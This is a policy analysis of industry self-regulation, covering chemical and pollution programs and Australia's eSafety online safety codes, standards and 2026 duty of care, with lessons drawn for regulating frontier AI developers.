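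King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of an operator to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest from this contrast that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. Two cases can't establish that, but the chemical industry did move in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's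 *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial checks also appear to be necessary.

### Joining under pressure

The EPA's voluntary 33/50 program asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The targets were not enforceable. The agency invited some 10,000 companies, and 1,294 joined.

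Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, suspected that companies joined the EPA's voluntary pollution-reduction program partly to face fewer inspections. The EPA had said that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that it would not affect how closely a company was scrutinized. But the manufacturers that joined were those with the most to gain from less scrutiny.

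| | 165 participants | 160 non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 34,400 | 5,000 |
| Average clean-air inspections per company, 1989–90 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| Companies that faced a clean-air enforcement action, 1989–90 | 42% | 10% |
| Average change in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991–95 (companies with data for both years) | −50% | −34% |

Participants were much larger, which explains part of the gap in inspections. About half of the sample joined, and with size, industry and other characteristics held constant, a recent enforcement action still made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Participants also got the relief the EPA had said it would not give. By 1995, participation had cut inspections of a plant by 26 or 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 percent. These reductions came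 on top of any that a plant earned by polluting less.

Innes and Sam also estimate that by 1995 the program had reduced participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. This estimate is much less certain, because companies that already planned to cut their emissions had a strong reason to join and take credit. Innes and Sam correct for this, but the correction depends on their model of why companies join. In 1999, Khanna and Damon estimated the effect at less than 19 percent, and in 2007 Vidovic and Khanna argued that it disappeared once they allowed for changes over time that affected all companies. Innes and Sam also allowed for such changes, in a broader range of manufacturers, and still found a large effect. However, at least 70 percent of it came in the first year, which fits plans already under way at least as well as it fits new management habits.

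The 33/50 results fit Segerson and Miceli's threat model, but companies mostly wanted to avoid stricter enforcement of existing laws. Innes and Sam have only indirect evidence on the threat of new laws. Companies were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states with more Sierra Club members per head, where the environmental group might lobby more effectively for tighter rules. Their pollution releases were also roughly 3 percent lower where membership was 10 percent higher. The link with releases is only marginally significant, and Sierra Club membership may reflect many other things about a state.

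*Responding to Public and Private Politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) examined whether threats of regulation made companies more likely to disclose their climate strategies publicly. It used data that companies gave in 2006 and 2007 to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a London-based group that publishes such information. These disclosures followed a wave of shareholder resolutions between 2004 and 2006, according to SSIR's *Shareholders Nudge Companies*. The study found that a company was more likely to disclose if states threatened to regulate its industry or other industries. Shareholder resolutions had the same effect, whether activists filed them against the company itself or against others in its industry.

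A threat may therefore influence companies well beyond its target, which is encouraging for a government that can't threaten every company at once. But disclosure costs far less than cutting emissions, and a company can describe its climate strategy without changing it. The finding that a threat can prompt disclosure is therefore useful but modest. The closest equivalent for a frontier AI developer would be publishing a safety framework.

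### Keeping the promise

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to examine whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act improved their compliance after promising to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor compliance record to begin with.

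The finding about explicit threats is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to get companies to sign a code. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a company that commits itself freely may feel some obligation to keep its word, while one that signs under duress has done what it was told once it signs. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten the companies they trust least, which might have broken their promises anyway. Controlling for past violations wouldn't fully rule this out, because a company's record captures only part of what a regulator knows about it.

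Companies seem to respond well to a steady chance of being caught and badly to an ultimatum. Heavy surveillance is itself a kind of threat, since an inspector who finds a violation can act on it. Either way, the result doesn't mean that companies behave best when they have nothing to fear, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional deterrence.

Their results also raise a doubt about the bargain that Innes and Sam describe. If surveillance is what makes companies keep their promises, a regulator that rewards a promise with fewer inspections makes the company less likely to keep it. Regulators can offer other rewards without reducing surveillance. A later EPA program offered participants faster reviews of water permits and more flexible air permits, although it also reduced surveillance by letting them report less often.

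The enforcement pyramid relies on regulators to play tit-for-tat. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) tested this on Australian businesses that had dealt with the competition regulator, measuring how each firm perceived its own and the regulator's reactions during an investigation. It also tested a restorative justice reading of responsive regulation, in which the regulator tries to resolve a breach through dialogue and repair of the harm.

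The study found little tit-for-tat enforcement in practice. Where it did occur, a small amount of evidence suggested that it changed firms' behavior, but none that it changed their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that the restorative approach affected attitudes, though none that it affected behavior. These results fit poorly with Braithwaite's hope that one strategy would work for both calculating and conscientious managers. However, the study relies on firms' own perceptions, and a manager who resented the investigation may remember the regulator as harsher than it was. If the regulator seldom used tit-for-tat, the data also include few cases that could show its effects.

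The wider literature is also inconclusive. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)*, published in 2020, summarizes a systematic review in which only 30 of more than 1,000 articles citing Ayres and Braithwaite's book directly measured how well responsive regulation performs. Those 30 covered 24 separate cases. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no clear difference or its success depended on how people applied it. Only half of the reports on the eight successes quantified the improvement, and many studies looked at reforms less than five years old. The review is more useful on how the approach can fail. Some companies have all the legally required systems on paper but don't use them, and in those cases close monitoring does more than a severe sanction held in reserve. Inspectors may also pursue easy cases and neglect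 hard ones.

### What carries over to frontier AI

These studies support outside checks more strongly than they support threats. Responsible Care had no outside checks, and its members did no better than other companies. Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises where regulators were watching. The results on threats conflict. Pressure from regulators led companies to join 33/50 and encouraged climate disclosure, but companies under explicit threats were less likely to keep their promises. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because joining a program is different from carrying it out. Companies that sign up because of a threat may well need more supervision than those that volunteer.

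A backstop is meant to make companies behave more safely because they expect binding rules if they fail to. None of the five studies measures that effect. Reid and Toffel examine the most similar threat, but the outcome they measure is disclosure. The pollution studies measure a more relevant outcome, but they cover companies that the EPA could already inspect and penalize, so they are better evidence about a regulator with existing powers than about a minister who promises to seek new ones.

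Another problem is that there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, whereas King and Lenox had about 1,500 firms to compare. Suppose that three of six developers sign a safety code, and that three of the six then improve. By chance alone, the three that improve would be exactly the three that signed one time in 20, and would include at least two signers half the time. No statistical method can establish much from six companies, particularly when each is watching what the others do.

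The outcome is even harder to measure. King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their analysis because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm, and used routine emissions instead. The worst AI catastrophes are rarer still. Suppose each of six developers has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a good code would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 30 percent without the code and 55 percent with it. A decade without one would be only weak evidence that the code had worked, and by then developers would have replaced their models many times.

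A regulator could track something more frequent, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards. That would be worth doing, but a failed test isn't harmful in itself, as a pound of arsenic is. It matters only if it predicts real harm, and it's unclear how well any such test predicts a catastrophe. Developers would also have to let the testers in. King and Lenox were able to do their study because American law requires factories to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be "almost impossible" in many other industries.

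In some ways, nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than the chemical industry does. Like frontier AI, it has few companies and rare but terrible accidents, and a single disaster can discredit every company. With so few companies, a regulator can know each one well, which partly makes up for the lack of statistics. But King and Lenox point out that regulation had reduced economic competition among nuclear operators, so an operator lost less by being careful. Frontier AI developers compete fiercely, and one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

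## Australia's first online safety codes and the two that were rejected, 2021 to 2024

Australia created its backstop before the industry had written any codes. The Online Safety Act 2021 gave the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, power over eight sections of the online industry, from social media companies to makers of internet-connected equipment. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for eight codes, accepted six, and replaced the other two with her own binding rules. The codes dealt mainly with child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda, but generative AI arrived while the industry was still drafting them, so the Commissioner had to handle it under a procedure that predated it.

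### The procedure

Under the Act, an industry code is a set of rules that industry associations draft and that become enforceable once the Commissioner registers them. An industry standard is a set of binding rules that the Commissioner writes where a code falls short. The text of the Act, published by the Commonwealth of Australia (2021), lays down these steps:

1. The Commissioner asks an association that represents a section of the industry to draft a code, and allows it at least 120 days.
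2. The association publishes a draft and gives the public and the companies in that section at least 30 days to comment.
3. The Commissioner may register the code if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on every matter of substantial relevance to the community.
4. If no code arrives, or the code lacks those safeguards, she may write a standard. She must first publish a draft and allow at least 30 days for comments.

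The Commissioner can also set interim targets, such as a preliminary draft within 60 days. If the industry misses a target, she may move to a standard without waiting for the final deadline, which discourages stalling.

Parliament can strike down, or "disallow", a standard, but according to eSafety, the Commissioner's office, it cannot disallow a code. Rules written by trade associations can therefore bind a whole section of the industry without parliamentary scrutiny. The difference makes codes quicker, but it also lets companies that dislike a standard lobby Parliament to disallow it.

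A company that breaches a code first receives a warning or a direction to comply, and faces a fine only if it ignores the direction. A breach of a standard can lead straight to a fine. In 2023 the maximum was A$687,500 per day for each offense, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*. eSafety has since put the maximum at A$49.5 million. The Commissioner can also seek an injunction or accept a court-enforceable undertaking.

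The arrangement resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that an association writes one code for its whole section instead of each company writing its own.

### From eight failures to five codes

eSafety began discussing the codes with the industry in mid-2021, and the Act came into force in January 2022. On 11 April 2022 the Commissioner formally requested all eight codes, at first with a deadline of 9 September, as eSafety (2024) recounts in its explanation of one of the later standards. She then changed the deadline, and six associations, whose members included companies such as Google and Meta, submitted their drafts in November.

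In February 2023 the Commissioner sent back all eight drafts with her objections and what she called a final opportunity to fix them. According to InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns*, every draft had problems with reporting timeframes, and seven had inadequate systems for detecting and removing the worst material. Seven also applied to "Australian end-users" instead of "end-users in Australia", which would have made a user's residence matter more than their location. The associations published these drafts only after complaints about secrecy, including from the Greens senator David Shoebridge.

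The associations resubmitted the codes on 31 March 2023. Two months later the Commissioner accepted five of them, covering social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment. She registered the five on 16 June, according to Communications Alliance (2023), one of the associations. They took effect on 16 December, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2023).

In February, the draft social media code did not look much better than the ones that were rejected. eSafety's *Statement of Preliminary Views* (2023) on that draft found inadequate safeguards on three matters, and its *Statement of Preliminary Views* (2023) on the messaging draft identified four. The social media companies then agreed to enough changes for the Commissioner to accept their code. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for accepting it, the largest services must proactively detect known child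 sexual abuse and pro-terror material, invest in ways to disrupt new material, and report to eSafety every year. They and mid-sized services must remove child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material within 24 hours of identifying it. Small, low-risk services have few duties.

The two rejected codes covered what the Act calls "relevant electronic services", such as messaging, email, dating and online games, and "designated internet services", a broad category that includes most apps and websites as well as file storage. In the decision it announced in June 2023, eSafety objected that the first code did not require email services and some partly encrypted messaging services to detect known abuse material. The second code did not require this of storage services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive.

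In an Australian Government statement, the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, thanked the industry for its work and said ministers had noted the decision, but she did not strongly defend the Commissioner. The government did leave the Commissioner free to proceed, which mattered because the minister can give her written directions on how to use her power to make standards.

### The search code

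The Commissioner postponed her decision on the search engine code. While the industry was finishing the code, Microsoft and Google announced that they would build generative AI into their search engines. The draft lacked adequate safeguards for search engines that could produce abusive images as well as find them, so she gave the industry four weeks to submit a new version.

The eSafety Commissioner accepted the redrafted search engine code in September 2023. According to eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, search companies must take steps to keep abuse material out of their results and to stop people using their built-in AI to generate synthetic versions of it.

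Sending the search engine code back for redrafting was the quickest success of the process. It produced acceptable rules in about three months, whereas the Commissioner took a year to write and register standards to replace the two rejected codes. The industry knew that she could write a standard if the redraft failed. The companies had also only just begun to add generative AI to search, and safeguards are usually cheaper to include at that stage than later.

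The timing was also lucky, because if the Commissioner had registered the search code shortly before the announcements, she could not have imposed a replacement until the code had been in place for at least 180 days. She would then have had to notify the industry of the deficiencies, wait for it to fix them, and consult on a draft standard if it didn't. The industry could have offered a better code sooner, but she could not have forced it to. A regulator of frontier AI would need a faster way to reopen rules it has already approved, because new capabilities will often appear after approval.

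### What the storage code left out

eSafety's main complaint in its *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for rejecting the code for apps, websites and storage concerned known child sexual abuse material, meaning images that a recognized organization has already verified and recorded in a database. A service can find copies by hash matching, in which software turns each image into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints in the database. eSafety had suggested that all storage services do this, but the associations replied that they could not agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings".

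eSafety replaced the rejected code with its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). The table compares the two documents' rules for storage services.

| Issue | Rejected code | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Known child sexual abuse material | No duty to look for it | The service must use appropriate systems and technologies to detect it, and must remove it |
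| Known pro-terror material | No duty to look for it | The service must detect its distribution, but must look for it in stored files only if it has reason to suspect a user whose files other people have also opened |
| New abuse material | No duty to act against it or invest in ways to deter it | The service must deter and disrupt it, and must fund development work if it has at least 500,000 monthly users in Australia |
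| The service's own terms of use | No duty to enforce them if the service considered itself unable to review the material | The service must enforce them once it knows of a breach, and must be able to show in court what it did |

The last row matters most for other industries. The rejected code would have given fewer duties to a company that had built its service so that it couldn't see what users stored. eSafety worried that companies would judge what was possible by their existing systems and never improve them. It suggested that a company that can't examine a file could still make inquiries or warn the user. A frontier AI code could have the same flaw if it required developers to act only on dangers that their own tests revealed, because they could then reduce their duties by testing less.

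### Scanning and encryption

eSafety published drafts of both standards in November 2023 and invited comments. The most heated dispute was over end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A provider can't compare an encrypted photo with a database unless it weakens the encryption or checks the photo on the user's own device.

When it announced the drafts, eSafety said it was not asking anyone to break end-to-end encryption, but that encryption was no "free pass" to do nothing. It gave the example of WhatsApp, which scans the unencrypted parts of its service, such as profile pictures and group names, and makes about a million reports of child sexual exploitation a year.

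The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia had already criticised the plan after the June 2023 decision. It argued that scanning private communications would produce false matches, discourage whistleblowers from using secure messaging, and set a precedent for scanning other kinds of content. It also complained that civil society groups had little say.

False matches are a weak objection to hash matching, because eSafety gives a false positive rate of 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used matching tool. At that rate, a service that checked a billion images a day would wrongly flag one about every 50 days. The objection is much stronger against software designed to recognize new abuse material, since eSafety conceded in 2023 that in many cases nobody had yet effectively tested and deployed such tools at scale. Accurate matching also does not remove the worry about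 precedent, because a system that can check files against one database can check them against another. The best protection against that is legal, since any significant extension of the standard would require a new consultation and could be disallowed.

Communications Alliance (2024) made more detailed objections for the industry:

- The draft's test of "technical feasibility" focused too much on cost. It should also cover security, privacy, and whether a provider controls the technology or can view the material at all.
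- Telephone companies might break a 1979 law on intercepting communications if they monitored messages, and some would have to rebuild old email systems over several years.
- No usable database of known pro-terror material existed, and deciding whether such material was unlawful required human judgment about its context.
- Companies might need 12 months or longer to comply, instead of the proposed six.

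It also cited a 2022 survey it had commissioned with the Digital Industry Group, in which 80 percent of Australians wanted some suspicion of wrongdoing before a company scanned anything. The sponsors had an obvious interest in that answer. Even so, only 45 percent preferred no scanning for restricted content at all.

eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) and *Post consultation changes to the Relevant Electronic Services Standard* (2024) list several concessions the Commissioner made. Providers of end-to-end encrypted services don't have to build a way to decrypt messages or make their encryption less effective. No provider has to create a systemic weakness, or use a system or technology that isn't "reasonably practicable". What counts as appropriate now depends partly on the level of risk. Messaging services that had faced annual reporting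 must report only when eSafety asks, and dating services no longer have to look for known pro-terror material.

The encryption clause mostly put in writing what eSafety had already promised. The practicability exception was a larger concession, though eSafety says that cost or a company's business model is not enough on its own to justify it. A provider that relies on one of the exceptions to the detection duties must still take "appropriate alternative action", so the exception does not simply restore the old loophole for providers that consider themselves incapable of detection. Under the messaging standard, eSafety's *Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), the Commissioner can demand a report that describes and justifies that action. This is a sensible compromise if she has the staff to challenge the reports.

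The eSafety Commissioner held firm on the main points. Companies still had to detect known material and had only six months to prepare. How reported in *eSafety mandates file scanning technology, but offers flexibility* that she had not backed down on scanning.

### The duties for generative AI

The rejected code for apps and websites had no separate category for generative AI. The standard that replaced it has two such categories, and another category covers most developers that supply models to other businesses.

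The strictest rules apply to a "high impact generative AI" service, which lets users produce material and is capable of generating synthetic pornography or content that Australia would refuse to classify. The draft had been broader. Tremau (2024), an online safety company, quotes it as covering any service whose model could foreseeably generate such material. In the final version, a service falls outside the category if its controls make the risk "immaterial". This gives companies a good reason to add safeguards, because effective ones spare them most of the duties below. "Nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, fall within the category if they lack effective controls. For child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, a service in this category must:

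- prevent its generative AI features from producing the material;
- regularly test its models for the risk, and promptly adjust them after a test;
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs;
- make AI-generated material distinguishable, for example by embedding a marker of its origin;
- warn users who look for abuse images, and direct users to places where they can report it or seek help.

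The second category covers "model distribution platforms", websites where users upload AI models for others to download. eSafety (2024) calls them online marketplaces for models. Communications Alliance objected that such a platform has no control over a model after someone downloads it, so it can't scan prompts or outputs. eSafety largely accepted this and dropped several duties. A platform must still deter misuse and require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimize the risk of abuse. If it learns that someone has used a model to make abuse or pro-terror material, it must act, for instance by restricting access to the model.

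The lightest rules apply to developers that supply models for other businesses to build into their products. They must hand over certain information on request and notify eSafety when they change a feature in a way that makes high-impact material significantly more likely. eSafety said it had limited their duties while the market developed and the government considered broader regulation.

Communications Alliance had itself argued that the original developer controls a model, while the business that offers it to users often can't change it. The standard makes allowances for a business that lacks this control, but requires little of the developer that has it. A frontier AI developer with its own consumer chatbot could face the stricter rules for that product, but not for selling other companies access to the same model.

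### Three and a half years

According to eSafety's *Regulatory information*, the Commissioner registered both standards on 21 June 2024. They took effect on 22 December, about three and a half years after drafting began, 32 months after the formal request, and nearly 19 months after she rejected the codes. Parliament had wanted her to make reasonable efforts to have codes registered within six months of the Act's commencement, or standards within twelve. The first codes were registered about 11 months late and the standards about 17 months late.

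AI companies released several generations of models in that time.

| Date | Codes and standards | AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Industry submits its first drafts | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Industry resubmits the codes | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | eSafety publishes draft standards | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo |
| June 2024 | eSafety registers the standards | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
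| December 2024 | The standards take effect | OpenAI releases the full version of o1 and announces o3 |

eSafety spent about six of the 19 months after the rejection writing drafts and seven on consultation and revision. Companies had the last six months to prepare. The Act requires only 30 days of consultation, so a regulator with a draft ready could move much faster.

At the 10 percent discount rate used in the earlier example, a 19-month wait reduces the value of a threatened standard by about 14 percent if the standard stays useful indefinitely, and by nearly half if it is obsolete two years after it takes effect. A duty to compare files with a database goes out of date slowly, so Australia could tolerate a slow backstop for storage services. A standard for testing frontier models might be out of date before it came into force.

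Rejecting the codes and starting again in 2023 caused a delay, but it let the Commissioner write rules for generative AI that the industry's draft had lacked.

### What the threat won

The clearest evidence that the threat worked is that all eight codes failed in February 2023 and five passed four months later, after the industry made what the Commissioner called "significant amendments". A sixth, the search code, passed after it was redrafted. In all six cases, the companies accepted enforceable duties and the Commissioner did not have to write a standard.

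It is harder to say how much the companies changed their behavior. According to eSafety, most large companies already used tools such as PhotoDNA, so a promise to detect known images may have required little change from the biggest social networks. The code made it harder for them to stop, and it applied to large competitors that had done less. But there is no comparison group, and stricter wording doesn't prove that services removed more material.

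The threat failed where eSafety wanted storage and messaging companies to start scanning. Privacy was a serious reason to refuse, but the companies also had little to lose by refusing, because the Commissioner was asking for much the same detection duty that she would later impose. By refusing, even a company that was almost certain she would go ahead could postpone the duty by well over a year, argue for exceptions in another consultation, and hope that Parliament would disallow the standard.

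A backstop therefore needs to be either somewhat harsher than the code a regulator would accept or imposed very quickly. Australia's was harsher in some respects, because companies under a standard can be fined without first receiving a direction and because it added new duties on generative AI. But the industry could hardly have predicted those duties when it began drafting, and it won exceptions by holding out.

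Cooperation did not guarantee softer treatment either, because some companies whose section of the industry had produced an acceptable code could still fall under the messaging standard. That standard overrides any industry code, and eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about applying the correct Unlawful Material Standard or Code* explains that it covers some services that people usually think of as social media.

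The Commissioner gained a reputation for carrying out her threats, which Halfteck considers one way to make later threats credible. The second round of codes, mainly about children's access to pornography and other harmful material, formally began on 1 July 2024, ten days after she registered the standards.

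## Australia's second round of codes, their enforcement and the 2026 duty of care

The Commissioner had shown just before the second round that she would write standards when codes fell short. She didn't have to in the second round, because the industry eventually produced nine codes she could accept. Fourteen months after she registered the last of them, Parliament passed a law to replace both codes and standards with a duty placed directly on each company.

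### Nine codes in two batches

The new codes were meant to keep children away from pornography, violent material and content about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. According to eSafety, the codes were due on 19 December 2024, but the Commissioner granted several extensions at the industry's request, partly so that the associations could take account of Australia's new minimum age for social media. The associations submitted their drafts in February and March 2025. In April the Commissioner told them that none was good enough and gave them until 20 May to resubmit.

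InnovationAus' *Adult content codes redrafted after eSafety pushback* reports her reasons. The drafts left parents to switch on protections that should have been on by default. Important codes contained no age checks, so services could not have known which users were children. The drafts also did too little about AI chatbots and companions that simulate sexual interactions. She had raised similar concerns about several earlier drafts. DIGI, an association of large digital platforms, replied that the revised codes matched and sometimes went beyond the laws of other countries. Even if that is true, the Act requires a code to provide appropriate safeguards, and foreign laws can be inadequate too.

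In June 2025 the Commissioner accepted three codes, for search engines, internet providers and companies that host other businesses' data. She wanted more from the other six, which covered app stores, devices, social media, messaging, and other apps and websites. In a speech reported in Everingham's *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes*, she said that if those codes still fell short, "I will move to set mandatory standards".

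Chatbots were one of the main unresolved issues. The Commissioner said school nurses had told her office about children as young as 10 who spent up to five hours a day with chatbots, some of which directed them towards harmful sexual acts. She called these reports anecdotal, and they don't show how common the problem was. The associations had already indicated that they would make some of the changes she wanted, and on 9 September 2025 she registered the remaining six codes. They require a service whose chatbot can produce sexual material, or encourage self-harm or suicide, to keep that material from children, with age checks where the risk is high. The first three codes took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026.

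The threat of a standard therefore led to a concession on AI companions within five months of the April rejection. But the whole process was no quicker, since the second round took 20 months from its formal start until the last code took effect, the same as the first five codes. The Commissioner did avoid the extra year she had needed to write the two standards. An association still lost nothing by opening with a weak draft, because at worst the Commissioner would write to ask for a better one.

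### What happened to companies that broke the rules

eSafety's best-known early fines had nothing to do with codes. They punished companies for failing to answer questions. Australia also has a list of Basic Online Safety Expectations, which describe what the government thinks services should do. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the expectations themselves, but eSafety can order it to report on how it meets them, and can fine it for a late or incomplete answer.

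| Company | What eSafety did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| X | Fined it A$610,500 in October 2023 for incomplete answers about child sexual exploitation | X challenged the notice and lost in the Federal Court in 2024 and on appeal in 2025 |
| Telegram | Fined it A$957,780 in February 2025 for answering about five months late | Telegram said it would appeal |
| British operator of "nudify" services | Warned it formally in September 2025 that it was breaching the standard for apps and websites | The operator had blocked Australian users by late November |
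| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Raised concerns in 2025 about Australians' misuse of models on the platform | Hugging Face changed its terms to make uploaders reduce the risk of abuse |
| Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI | Ordered the four AI companion providers in October 2025 to explain how they protected children | The new codes' duties on companions began five months later |

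The nudify case was an early test of the generative AI duties that the Commissioner had added to the first-round standards. The operator's sites drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and pupils had used them to make fake nude images of their classmates. The operator withdrew from Australia after a warning, without a fine. Withdrawal is a good result for a service like this, although users can move to a rival or disguise their location.

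A frontier AI developer can't be expected to respond the same way. A nudify operator earns little in Australia and has no lawful business there to protect, so it leaves easily and nobody influential complains. If a major developer withdrew a chatbot that millions of Australians used at work, the government would be under pressure to give way. Hugging Face is a more encouraging example, because it is a legitimate company that stayed and changed its terms, though the effect of that change depends on how well the company enforces it.

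X disputed which rules applied to it. InnovationAus reported that the company went to the Federal Court in May 2025 to seek an exemption from the messaging standard. Breaking a standard, unlike breaking a code, can lead directly to a fine. Because the industry is divided into eight sections, each with its own code or standard, a company with a varied service can go to court over which one applies.

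None of these cases tested the A$49.5 million maximum. When the last of the new codes took effect in March 2026, eSafety said it would act where it found "systemic non-compliance". That priority makes sense for a small regulator overseeing thousands of services, where most individual failures do limited harm. It would be a poor rule for frontier AI, because a single failure could do more harm than a pattern of small ones.

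### The statutory review

The government appointed Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of the competition regulator, to lead the independent review that the Online Safety Act required. She delivered her report in October 2024. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), an official summary of the case for the new law, sets out her conclusions about codes.

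Rickard thought the existing system had brought important protections but could no longer cope with the scale and complexity of online harm. It focused on removing harmful material after it appeared, and relied on unenforceable expectations alongside the codes and standards. A code that deals with particular kinds of content barely addresses a recommendation algorithm that keeps showing a depressed teenager similar content. Rickard recommended an overarching duty of care that would require services to prevent foreseeable harm from their own design, as in Britain and the European Union.

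The summary describes the code procedure as "burdensome and complicated" and lists moving beyond it "without creating safe harbours for platforms" among the benefits of reform. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a company from liability as long as it follows a code. It gives companies certainty, but also a reason to ignore any danger that the code's drafters missed.

These criticisms have merit, but Rickard reported before the industry had submitted the second round of codes. She could judge the slow first round but not the second, in which nobody had to write a standard. The government also did not commission a new comparison of codes and duties before it legislated. It used her review in place of a full impact analysis, and the Office of Impact Analysis checked the review's relevance but not its quality.

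### The duty of care

The government responded to the review on 14 April 2026, according to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), and published a draft bill on 8 September. The government had no majority in the Senate, so it made a deal with the Greens on 24 November. The next day the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

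Under the Act, online services must "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), had required a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". The final wording seems to shift weight from the result to the steps a company takes. The law covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media.

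The draft defines a safe environment as one that protects everyone from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, and children from a wider range of harms. Seriously harmful material and conduct includes child sexual abuse, threats of rape or death, support for terrorism, and instructions for committing a crime, which could cover a chatbot that explains how to attack a computer network. The harms to children also include pornography, bullying and the promotion of disordered eating. For social media users under 16, the draft also treats some design features, such as endless feeds, as harmful in themselves.

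Each company must assess its own risks in writing every year, as Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, confirms of the final law. The draft spells out how:

1. The company identifies every reasonably foreseeable risk, what causes it and whom it might affect.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is.
3. It records what it is doing about the risk, how well it expects that to work, and why.
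4. It repeats the exercise before any change to the service that could create new risks.
5. It keeps the assessment for six years, and hands it over within 30 days if the Commissioner asks.

The Commissioner could not quickly reopen a code once she had registered it, which nearly caused a problem with the search code in 2023. The fourth step fixes this weakness because the new duty requires a company to consider a feature's dangers before adding it, whether or not the regulator has noticed.

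This is meta-regulation, like the American rules that require each meat plant to write its own hazard plan. The usual danger is that the plan becomes paperwork. The draft would let the Commissioner set the benchmarks for companies' assessments, which should make it harder for them to submit long assessments that don't measure anything.

### Penalties, powers and dates

The draft set the maximum penalty for breaching the duty at 60,000 penalty units. The maximum for a company is five times that for an individual, or about A$109 million at A$364 per penalty unit, the value given in Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*. The Greens' amendments raised the ceiling to 5 percent of global revenue. For a company with revenue of A$100 billion, that is A$5 billion, about a hundred times the maximum for breaching a code.

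A fine of that size is hard to impose for an ordinary failure, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have predicted. The draft also lets the Commissioner take milder steps, such as issuing a formal warning or a direction to make specific changes. A company that ignores a direction is liable to a penalty for that too.

The Greens also won a right for people to sue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), points out that the original plan aimed to prevent harm but gave no dedicated route to compensation. The right also means that enforcement no longer depends entirely on one regulator's budget and willingness to act, which was part of why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted third parties to be able to go to court. The right will work better for a person with a documented injury than for the public at large, because nobody can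 sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

The draft gives the Commissioner much stronger powers to investigate. She could demand documents and answers, or summon people and question them on oath. Anyone who refused would risk up to 12 months in prison. They could not refuse on the grounds that an answer might incriminate them, though in most cases their answers could not be used against them personally. University researchers she approved could obtain data from companies. They and the Commissioner could also use "sock puppet" accounts (accounts under a false identity) to see how a service treats, say, a 14-year-old. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a report by the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, shows that the bill still included the investigative powers, data access and sock puppets in November.

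Some powers came into force almost at once. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the Commissioner can already issue removal and blocking notices against apps and websites mainly intended or used to make fake nude images. She no longer has to rely on operators leaving voluntarily. In the draft, these notices go to app stores and search engines, which are few, well known and easy to fine, unlike nudify operators.

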